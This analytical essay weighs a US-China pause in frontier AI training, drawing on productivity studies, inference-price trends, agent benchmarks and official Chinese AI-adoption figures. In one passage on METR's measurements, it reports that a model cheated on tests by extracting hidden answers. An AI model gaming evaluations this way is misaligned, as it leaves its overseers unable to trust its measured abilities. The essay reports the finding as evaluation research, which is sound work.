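Amodei's plan treats China and the United States differently. His proposed law would bind American frontier companies, while for China he wants chip controls and limits on the remote use of data centres. He has also backed measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese developers would be free to train whatever they liked, but with fewer chips and less scope for distillation. A chip shortage would affect inference as well as training, so the plan that restricts training least could harm a Chinese factory more than a capability ceiling that applied to everyone. Not all of that harm could be attributed to pacing, because Washington has been tightening chip controls without any slowdown in AI development.

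### Which models China could replace

Pacing under equal rules and a cap of 10²⁶ would barely affect AI Plus. Chinese developers could fine-tune, distil and sell industry models much as they do now, and keep replacing the general models these are built on with better ones. A ceiling at today's best capability would also allow replacement, but once Chinese models reached it, new ones could only be cheaper or more convenient. A cap of 10²⁵ might prevent a direct successor to K3 at first, although better methods would gradually make one possible.

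Only the low cap, combined with its research ban, would stop Chinese developers from replacing their best general models with anything as good. The crack detectors and most industry models would survive even those restrictions. The halt would hurt the agents most, because they need a strong general model and a lot of reinforcement learning, and the draft limits both.

Negotiators might eventually agree to the low cap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, names the MIRI draft as one of two possible models for an international deal that would follow an American pause in AI research. The pause would buy time and show China that Washington is serious. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest starting with transparency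 and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages, so Beijing might reasonably ask whether a mild agreement was only the first stage.

### How a halt would end

The length of a halt could matter as much as its terms, because the low cap would cost China far less over two years than over twenty. Amodei hopes that pacing will add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, while Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt that lasts decades.

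Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has asked advocates of a pause what measurable goal America and China would have to meet before the pause ended, who would decide whether they had met it, and what would happen if they disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces his questions.

Alexander's imaginary supporter outlines an answer in which the two countries agree in advance on a red line that starts the pause and green lines, in the form of adequate methods of control, that allow them to wind it down. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These aims are reasonable, but two rival governments could argue about them indefinitely. The draft begins with an executive council of the United States and China. If both had to agree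 before training resumed, either government could keep the halt going after the other wanted to leave. Washington might do this just as China's chip industry was catching up.

Ball also asks how the two countries would stop money and talent from going elsewhere. He wonders whether America would need capital controls to keep investors from funding chip plants and laboratories abroad, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports. He notes that such measures are typical of autocracies, and asks whether the agreement should instead include every country able to host large data centres. Scher and colleagues say the agreement has to be global. They expect a deal between America and China alone to last only a couple of years before the next closest competitor catches up.

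These controls would be less of a change for China, which already restricts the movement of capital. But they would still be a burden that calculations based on FLOP don't measure. A Chinese engineer who could no longer work on new architectures at home might want to leave, and if the government let her go, China could lose her skills permanently.

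## How much existing models can deliver without successors

The claim that China would lose little from a halt rests mostly on the overhang. The claim holds only if existing models can do far more for the Chinese economy than they do now, and keep doing so for years.

AI can deliver further gains if more people use existing models and use them better, if those models become cheaper to run and easier to connect to a firm's other systems, or if developers train better ones. A halt would prevent developers from training better models but would still allow wider use of existing ones. Its effect on cost and integration would depend on its terms.

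The best evidence on all three comes from software, because programmers took up AI early and leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. But the main studies were not designed to measure Chinese firms, and their results may not apply to a foundry or a hospital.

### More use of the same models

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to check and then added to the product). The company put no limit on how much AI its developers used, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

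It took ten months to reach the target. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use the tools accounts for a factor of about 1.12, and developers' accumulated use afterwards accounts for another 1.31.

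Believers in the overhang would expect that pattern, since people kept getting more out of AI long after they first had it. But Anthropic released three new models during the study, and many programmers regarded two of them as big advances. The heaviest users would have gained most from those models, so some of the apparent benefit of practice may have come from better AI. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects and could not. In their test, a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if the company had been limited to the models of mid-2025.

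*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to an answer by comparing three generations of coding tools. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The first generation suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, the second consists of agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer, and the third consists of agents that work on a task alone. Developers with first-generation tools saved about 40% more changes to their code. Adding the second generation raised the increase to 140%, and adding the third raised it to 180%.

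Independent evidence supports the lowest of these figures. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials, covering 4,867 developers, in which companies gave the early tools to a randomly chosen group. Developers with the tools completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the result is consistent with 40%. Similarly large randomised trials of the later agents would be more useful here, because people who choose to adopt an agent may be about to start a busy project anyway.

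Much less of the extra work reached customers. With all three generations of tools, developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages of production that people still control, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

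A simplified version of their model, with one stage instead of several, shows what that number implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human work that turns code into a product. Both start at 1 and, purely for illustration, have equal weight:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8, finished output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by 26%. But if the human stage doubled its capacity while code rose 2.8-fold, output would reach about 2.3 times its starting level.

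A firm in this position would gain a great deal from faster review but almost nothing from a model that only writes more code. It could speed up review by reorganising the work around the AI it has, or by waiting for a model so reliable that its code needs little checking. He and colleagues found some evidence that reorganising works. As the load on each reviewer doubled at the company they studied, the share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though this is a crude test of quality that would miss undiscovered security holes.

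McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 covers many more industries but relies on what respondents say about their own employers. Among respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The share of all respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, and the share who reported a large effect stayed at about 6%.

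These results support the view that a halt would cost little, at least if it were short. Models improved greatly in the year between the two surveys, but the share of firms profiting from them did not change, so better models did not remove whatever was holding the other firms back. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them personally more productive, so there seem to be gains that firms have not yet worked out how to turn into profit. The few firms with large profits from AI were more likely to have redesigned their work around it.

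But profit doesn't fully measure what a country gains. If every foundry in a province cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them all to cut prices, and the benefit will go to the car makers who buy the castings. The question about "any" effect also doesn't measure the effect's size, so a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answer both years.

### Cheaper running, but of which model?

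Price matters more as people use AI more heavily. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. If running costs kept falling quickly during a halt, many more Chinese firms could afford agents.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They worked out what it cost to run models through standard tests of science, mathematics and software repair, and then fitted an equation of this form:

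log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time, and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how quickly the price falls for a fixed score.

The model that reaches last year's score at a tenth of last year's price is usually a newer one that had to be trained. Discounts on existing models would continue under a halt, but they usually aren't the reason for these price drops.

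Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which builds on their figures, gives a factor of about 1.3 for cheaper hardware. For algorithms on the science test, it gives a central estimate of 3.2, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The rest of the fall in prices comes from sellers cutting their margins to compete, which cannot go on forever.

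Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithms" as a broad category. It includes distillation and better training data, which require training, and would also cover more efficient software for running a finished model, which does not. They do not divide the category further, so the effect of a strict halt on prices is very uncertain. The table shows this uncertainty for a job that costs 100 yuan today.

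| What continues during the halt | Price falls each year by a factor of | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware only | 1.3 | 46 yuan |
| Hardware and all algorithmic progress | 3.9 | 1.7 yuan |
| The whole trend, low estimate | 5 | 0.8 yuan |
| The whole trend, high estimate | 10 | 0.1 yuan |

A high compute cap or a ceiling on capability would leave China near the second row. The low cap with its research ban would put China between the first and second rows. China might not get the first row in full, because the hardware figure is based on AI chips sold on the world market, and American export controls keep many of those chips out of China.

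A recent release shows how closely price and training are linked. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company says it beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%. If both figures are right, the new model apparently used well under half the tokens, which accounts for most of the saving. A customer limited to the old model might have got the 20% discount but not the rest.

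Prices have also fallen unevenly. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Simple jobs such as sorting forms are already cheap, so a slower decline would hardly matter to a town hall, but it would matter to a company that wants hundreds of capable agents. Running the best model has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as models have grown and spent longer reasoning. A halt would spare buyers that increase, but they would also miss the improvements the extra money would have bought.

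### What each generation has added

The clearest sign that new models matter comes from freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index*, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. In the original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agents completed fewer than 3% of the projects.

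Success has risen quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates for successive Anthropic models:

| Model | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

(The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference too small to matter.)

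Better integration explains some of the improvement. The testers gave the two newest models in the table stronger supporting software, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work and sends it back for correction. The published results do not include an older model with the same software, so they do not show how much the software helps by itself. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both had the new software. Fable 5's success rate was nearly double that of Opus 4.8, although it also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more.

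This is the strongest evidence against a large overhang. If the best model tested fails on five projects out of six, wider adoption would not let firms hand over most of this work. A firm that gave every employee Fable 5 could still get useful drafts, though, and the index gives no credit for a drawing that an architect could fix in an hour.

OpenAI's figures for its own research staff show a similar rise. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs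 but only 25% at writing code for systems that serve models to users.

A success rate of 46% is useful to a researcher who can see at a glance that an attempt has failed, but much less useful to a factory that wants to leave an agent alone overnight. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 50% or to 80%. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put the 50% figure at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% figure at only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. The previous records were 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes.

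By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 14 hours with 50% reliability, and tasks of about one hour with 80% reliability. The comparison with earlier models is rough, because METR had changed its set of tasks and later lowered its recent estimates somewhat. Still, newer models could do longer tasks reliably, though task length had grown more slowly at 80% reliability than at 50%. Many businesses would want better than 80%, which would limit them to even shorter tasks.

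More recent readings are hard to obtain. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that its tests contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers, that its result depended heavily on how the testers treated the cheating. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

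The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate progress because they favour tasks with a clear right answer. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how they use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in forecasts based on METR's chart. He does not deny that the models improved. If he is right, China may lose less from a halt than a reader of the benchmarks might fear, but his data come from two companies that build AI.

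Only one of these studies randomly assigned people to older and newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models, or none, for professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Using any model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. Using a model one year newer cut the time per task by about 8%. So access to AI mattered much more than having the latest version, though 8% a year adds up to a third less time after five years.

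Merali uses these results to predict that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years if models keep improving. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, labour's share of costs, and the average gain on those tasks halfway through the decade:

0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 19.9%

The same calculation can be run with the models frozen, by putting the 81% gain in place of the 175% one:

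0.199 × 0.57 × 0.813 ≈ 9.2%

On these assumptions, slightly more than half of the decade's gain would depend on new models. That share is probably too high for ordinary office work, because the 81% is an average over all 13 models, some of them weak, and the best existing model should already do better. The share could be too low for agents, because Merali's participants used plain chatbots with few tools. For tasks that needed several steps in other software, the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. On the freelance projects, progress is much faster once models have the right tools.

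The experiment also found that people were not getting the full benefit of existing models. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7, while people working with a model scored about 4.35, whichever model they had. People using the strongest models made the work worse than it would have been if the model had worked alone. A firm that taught its staff when to leave a good draft alone could improve its results without any new model.

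A halt would leave Chinese firms with agents close to the best available. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, but Moonshot's Kimi 3.1 Pro reaches 43.4% and Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 41%. Without successors, the Chinese agents would still fail more than half the time on work like this.

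### From the factory to the laboratory

How much this matters to AI Plus depends on what is holding back each of its main uses. The table gives a judgement for each use, but the evidence is much better for software than for the others.

| Use | Main bottleneck | Could existing models deliver most of the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | Data and integration | Yes |
| Production scheduling | Integration | Yes |
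| Software | Human review, then model capability | Perhaps half |
| Diagnosis from images | Integration and money | Yes |
| Broader medical advice | Model reliability | Probably not |
| Government services | Integration and money | Yes for routine cases |
| Robots | Model capability and data | Only for repetitive work |
| Science | Model capability and laboratory time | Depends on the field |

The biggest problem for engineers at the brake-disc plant may be a lack of photographs to train on, because a rare kind of crack might appear only a few times a year. A better general model could perhaps generate convincing pictures of cracks, but it could not fix bad lighting or install an arm to remove faulty parts. Scheduling is mostly an optimisation problem, and engineers had good methods for it decades before language models. The difficulty is getting the software information about which furnace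 is down and which order is late, which often only the foreman has.

McKinsey's survey is consistent with this. Manufacturing was one of the three functions where respondents most often said AI had cut costs, usually by 10% or less. But only 3% of respondents were scaling up agents in manufacturing, the lowest share of any function, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Factories seem to be saving money mainly with older, narrower tools, which a halt would leave in place.

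Software firms have more to lose from a halt. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches, and each generation increased how much code developers produced. Better models may help most with old code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% on projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% on older ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. A Chinese bank with thirty years of accumulated programs is more like the older projects. It might need a model that can understand its old system, or just a new system.

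Chinese hospitals were getting results from narrow medical AI well before the current models existed. In 2019 Wang Pu and colleagues published a randomised trial of software that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks possible growths. Among 1,058 patients at a hospital in Sichuan, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 29% of those examined with the software and 20% of those examined without it. Most of the extra growths were very small, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Bringing a tool like this to more hospitals takes equipment, regulatory approval and funding. But a doctor cannot rely on a general model that advises on a patient's whole history if it is right only four times out of five.

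Local governments mostly need AI for things it can already do, such as noticing that an application lacks a document. But their tax and housing records sit in separate systems, and many cannot afford to connect them. Better models might save them that cost by operating both systems as a clerk would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents would still need to become more reliable, since GPT-6 Astra failed about a quarter of the tasks.

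That possibility makes the middle column of the table less reassuring. Where later models would have done the integration cheaply, a halt would deprive China of those savings, even if existing models are good enough for the job itself.

Robots are the most obvious case where better models are needed. Existing models are good enough for a robot that carries boxes along a fixed route. But one that picks oily castings out of a bin, where no two lie the same way, needs better control and a lot of data from real attempts, which is expensive to collect. Whether a halt would stop this work depends on whether its terms classify robot-control models as narrow.

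How much existing models can speed up science depends on how researchers spend their time. A materials laboratory that takes a week to make and test each alloy will not go much faster because an AI proposes better candidates, unless the proposals are so good that it can skip most of the tests. For work done on computers, existing agents already seem very valuable. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. The respondents are heavy users at a company that sells the product, and the trade was hypothetical. They also said that the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models had mostly come from people, so current models may not yet be able to supply the ideas that a laboratory lacks.

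These bottlenecks will change. Once the foundry has put its orders, furnace readings and maintenance records into one system, missing data will no longer hold up its manager, who will start to notice the agent's mistakes. AI Plus spending on datasets and pilot projects would therefore make better models more valuable to China over time, so China would lose more by going without them.

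## How far AI has spread through China's economy

How soon a halt would hurt China depends partly on how far AI has already spread through its economy, which is hard to establish. On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cited a figure from the NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus, that put AI's penetration rate in China's key industries above 80%. A day later, an MIIT official said that over 30% of the country's sizeable manufacturers were using AI, according to CCTV News' *6600家、超1.2万亿元！我国人工智能产业规模迈上新台阶* (2026).

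### Two official figures

MIIT's figure is easier to interpret. It covers manufacturers "above the designated size", a statistical category for industrial firms with at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue from their main business. Roughly half a million industrial firms qualify, many of them not large. English-language reports often describe this category imprecisely. In March, Qazinform's *China's AI industry hits 1.2 tln yuan in 2025, says minister* (2026) gave the same 30% for manufacturing firms in general. In July, Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) gave it for "major large and medium-sized enterprises" and left out the restriction to manufacturing. Wei's *陸上半年AI開源大模型全球下載量破100億次 智慧算力年增177％* (2026) reports the July announcement with the correct category.

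None of these reports explains what a manufacturer has to do to count as a user, so one camera on one production line might be enough. The ministry also gave the figure as "over 30%" in March, July and December. Each time, the actual share could have been anywhere from 30.1% to 39.9%, so the announcements don't show how fast adoption is growing.

A research centre under MIIT put the adoption rate of AI in key manufacturing "scenarios", the Chinese policy term for particular uses such as quality inspection, at 34.2% for the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points on the year before (Ma and Wang, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). The centre also found that only 10.6% of manufacturers above the designated size were using large models to change how they do business, so most of the AI in Chinese factories seems to be the older, narrower kind. The brake-disc plant's crack detector, for example,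 would probably count towards MIIT's 30% but not towards the 10.6%. Since a frontier training halt would mainly affect general-purpose models, the 10.6% is probably the most useful official number here.

The NDRC's 80% figure for AI penetration in key industries is much harder to interpret. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its high-technology department, announced it on 7 July, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026). Global Times' *China's high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* took it to mean that many sectors had adopted AI widely. Neither article lists the key industries or explains what the figure is a percentage of, and the NDRC does not appear to have published a definition.

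One possible explanation is that the key industries include some that are well ahead of manufacturing. Sun Xin, an engineer at a state research institute for information technology, says AI spread first in fields such as search, social media and e-commerce. Finance, health care and transport have had notable results too, and he expects AI to go further into manufacturing and energy as digitalisation deepens (China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025) printed excerpts from the interview). But if the NDRC counts firms as MIIT does, this can explain the gap only under unlikely conditions. Let w be manufacturing's share of the firms counted, and suppose every firm in the other industries uses AI:

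30w + 100(1 − w) = 80, so w ≈ 0.29

Manufacturers could then make up at most 29% of the firms. With a more believable rate of 90% in the other industries, they could make up only 17%.

The 80% is also unlikely to be the share of tasks that use AI. MIIT has picked 15 flagship factories as models for the rest of the country, and World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿* reports that they use AI in "more than 70%" of their business scenarios. If that figure is right, even these factories are probably below 80%, and an ordinary firm in a key industry is unlikely to be ahead of them.

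The NDRC may instead count an industry or a large company as soon as anyone in it uses AI. Such a measure rises quickly. If a company has ten departments and each has an independent 15% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. IDC, a market research firm, found that over 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to build generative AI into core processes such as research and customer service. The share of such companies using any kind of AI anywhere may well be 80%.

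Other official statements also suggest that the 80% doesn't describe deep use. MIIT hopes to raise the penetration rate of industrial internet platforms, which connect machines and collect their data, to just over 55% by 2028, according to People's Daily's *MIIT targets 55% industrial internet platform penetration by 2028*. A factory can use AI without such a platform, but an AI system that schedules a whole plant needs that sort of data. The Xinhua article that gives the 80% also quotes the economist Zhu Keli, who says many earlier applications never got beyond sample projects and that AI Plus can enter large-scale use between 2026 and 2030.

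### Targets that nobody can check

The NDRC's figure of 80% and China's target of 70% by 2027 measure different things. The Opinions set targets for the 普及率, or prevalence, of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications". The NDRC's figure is a 渗透率, a rate of permeation, for AI in key industries. English accounts, including the official one in Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025), translate 普及率 as "penetration rate", and 渗透率 gets the same translation, so an English-speaking reader could easily conclude that China has already beaten its target.

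The target is hard to measure partly because it combines different things. China Electronics News (2025) treats it as a single rate for connected cars, AI phones, smart homes and agents, and calls 70% an optimistic estimate. It is unclear how to count a family with an AI phone, an ordinary car and no agent. For agents, even the denominator is unclear, since it could be people, firms or tasks. Sheehan adds that the text doesn't specify whether the rate applies to the six AI Plus fields or to the whole economy.

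Another problem is that people can own a device without using its AI. 24 Chasa's *Индустриите, свързани с изкуствения интелект в Китай, се очаква да отбележат 30%* (2026) reports that in July the NDRC expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. Suppose people keep a phone for four years, and AI phones make up 50%, 70%, 90% and then 100% of each year's sales. By the end, about 78% of phones in use would be AI phones, even if most owners never used the new features, and a halt to frontier training would hardly affect that share.

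Chongqing, a city of over 30 million people, shows how local officials handle such a target. In December 2025 the city's AI Plus action plan set targets for the adoption rate of above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and above 80% by 2027. In July 2026, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopted the national target of 90% for 2030. Its table of the city's 2025 position on each goal includes figures such as 85 high-quality datasets and 392 AI companies, but has only a dash for the adoption rate.

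Chongqing promised to pass 70% within about a year without publishing a starting figure. The plan classes the 90% as an expected target rather than a binding one. It also calls for the city to build a system to monitor key AI indicators in line with national arrangements. Some of the national groundwork was unfinished too. In November the NDRC was still promising guidelines for classifying AI scenarios, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警* (2026).

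### Chinese and American surveys

Outside surveys also leave it unclear how far AI has spread. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares three, and their results differ on which country is ahead. The table adds MIIT's figure and the US Census Bureau's measure of business use.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
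| McKinsey, March 2025 | People surveyed who use AI for work (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| US Census Bureau, July 2026 | Employers of all sizes that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | – | 22% |
| MIIT, December 2026 | Manufacturers above the designated size that use AI | Over 30% | – |

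China's lead is largest in the first survey, but that survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing generative AI. Chinese organisations may simply have been quicker to try it.

Microsoft's figure implies about 150 million Chinese users. By mid-2026, the official China Internet Network Information Center counted over 700 million users of generative AI, more than half the population, according to China Review News Agency's *中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人* (2026). Growth over a few months can hardly explain the difference. Microsoft bases its estimate on usage data from its own products, adjusted for its market share, so it could easily miss people who mostly use Doubao or DeepSeek. The Center surveys people directly and might well count someone who asked a chatbot one question.

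In the Chinese survey, about 76% of users said they use AI to answer questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. That 32.5% would be some 230 million people, which is much closer to Microsoft's number than the headline figure is.

MIIT's 30% and the Census Bureau's 22% don't establish that Chinese firms are ahead. MIIT leaves out the smallest manufacturers, which usually adopt new technology last. If there were five of them for every larger one, and a tenth of the small ones used AI, the rate for all manufacturers would be only about 13%. The American figure, by contrast, may be lowered by restaurants and building firms that have little use for AI. MIIT's statements also give no period comparable to the bureau's two weeks, so its total might include factories that tried AI last year and gave up.

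Other evidence suggests that China and the United States lead in different kinds of adoption. CSIS reports that China had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. But Chinese firms make relatively little use of cloud computing, which most companies elsewhere use to access large models. This pattern would fit the official Chinese data, in which AI of any kind is about three times as common among manufacturers as large models.

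AI adoption in one country can also depend on models from the other. The American company Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

### Sheehan's two cases, a year later

Sheehan was pessimistic about AI Plus because local governments were poor, investors were wary and integration was difficult. These problems could explain why so few factories use large models. He describes local governments that delay paying staff and contractors, and invent fines for businesses to raise money. A government in that position will praise AI Plus but is unlikely to buy much AI.

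He considers the loss of investors' trust an even deeper problem. Past government campaigns worked mainly by getting private investors excited. In his account, erratic and often hostile policy between 2018 and 2023 hurt many private investors and companies, and they are reluctant to follow the government into another favoured industry. Subsidies can't easily make up for this, because the best Chinese start-ups have usually avoided the paperwork and entanglement that come with state money.

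Investors showed little excitement in 2025, by his figures. By early September they had made 507 deals with Chinese AI companies, about as many as in all of 2024, but the deals were worth only $5.7 billion. AI companies outside China had raised around $100 billion over the same months. After DeepSeek's success early in the year, investment in Chinese AI companies rose slightly from May to July, but the increase was gone by August.

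Official announcements since then give no comparable total for private deals, but they show the state supplying more money itself. By January 2026 it had launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion), according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). That equals all the private investment Sheehan counted for 2024, although a fund normally spends its money over several years. In December MIIT still said it would use the fund to get private investors to put in more, which suggests they had not yet invested as much as the ministry wanted.

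Investors found it easier to sell their stakes, as Sheehan's optimistic case had predicted. In 2025, 114 companies raised $37.2 billion by listing in Hong Kong, and the chip designer Moore Threads listed in Shanghai. But the Hong Kong total covers every industry, not just AI, and money for chip designers doesn't necessarily reach the small specialist firms that would connect a foundry's furnaces to its order book. CSIS reports that about a third of the industries China subsidises get support for only one year, and that this uncertainty deters investors. On balance, Sheehan's argument about investment looks weaker than it did in 2025, but mostly for companies that build AI rather than those that install it.

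The optimistic case has several other parts. Sheehan thinks AI-driven science might be the most important of them, but none of the adoption figures above measures it separately. There is some evidence from 2026 on three others:

- **Political cover.** Officials do seem to be using their freedom to experiment. By July 2026 the NDRC and its partners had set up more than 30 national pilot bases and had got state-owned companies to open over 1,000 scenarios to AI suppliers. Opening a mine or a power station to trials costs little, but the announcement doesn't reveal how many trials led to lasting use.
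- **Freer data.** Besides friendlier copyright rulings, Sheehan expected the government to open up material that public money had paid for. The National Data Administration now has 106 organisations leading work on industry datasets. Chongqing wants to go from 85 high-quality datasets to 5,000 by 2030. A shared collection of casting defects is just what the brake-disc plant lacks, if its competitors are willing to contribute their own failures.
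- **Industrial depth.** China's laboratories and factories are close together, so engineers can test a robot, fix it and test it again quickly. The number of officially recognised smart factories rose from about 43,700 at the end of 2025 to over 56,000 in November 2026. That is fast growth, though it is still small beside half a million industrial firms, and most of the 2025 total had only the basic grade.

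MIIT says the 15 flagship factories have raised production efficiency by 29% on average. They have built more than 6,000 specialised models, an average of about 400 each, and Nanjing Iron and Steel alone uses 165 on its production lines. These are the ministry's best examples, so their results can't be generalised to ordinary plants. But they suggest that even China's most advanced factories rely heavily on industry models, most of which a halt would allow.

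Sheehan is pessimistic overall, partly because he thinks documents like the Opinions have most of their effect in the first two years or so, a period that would end around August 2027. If China succeeds anyway over five or ten years, he expects that an economic recovery, easier technology or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs will deserve the credit.

Fear of unemployment could slow adoption further. Sheehan mentions taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan against Baidu's robotaxis, and says the Opinions are the highest-level document he has seen that addresses job losses from AI. In November the NDRC promised to monitor those losses more closely. It wants AI to take over dangerous or dirty work first, such as mining, jobs at height and disaster relief. This makes political sense, but general-purpose models are most useful in offices, where they might replace people who like their jobs. Alexander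 may therefore have been too confident that Beijing can override such objections.

### Is the problem permanent?

Jeffrey Ding sees a more general weakness in how China spreads new technology, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". State-owned companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's R1 after its release in January 2025, but an account in Ding's newsletter ChinAI a few months later, quoted by Sheehan, described the adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

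In a foundry, shallow adoption might mean staff ask a chatbot about safety rules but nobody has connected it to the order system. The company could still announce that it had adopted DeepSeek. State-owned companies are the easiest for the Party to mobilise, but Sheehan points out that they are not known for technical talent or for adapting quickly to new technology.

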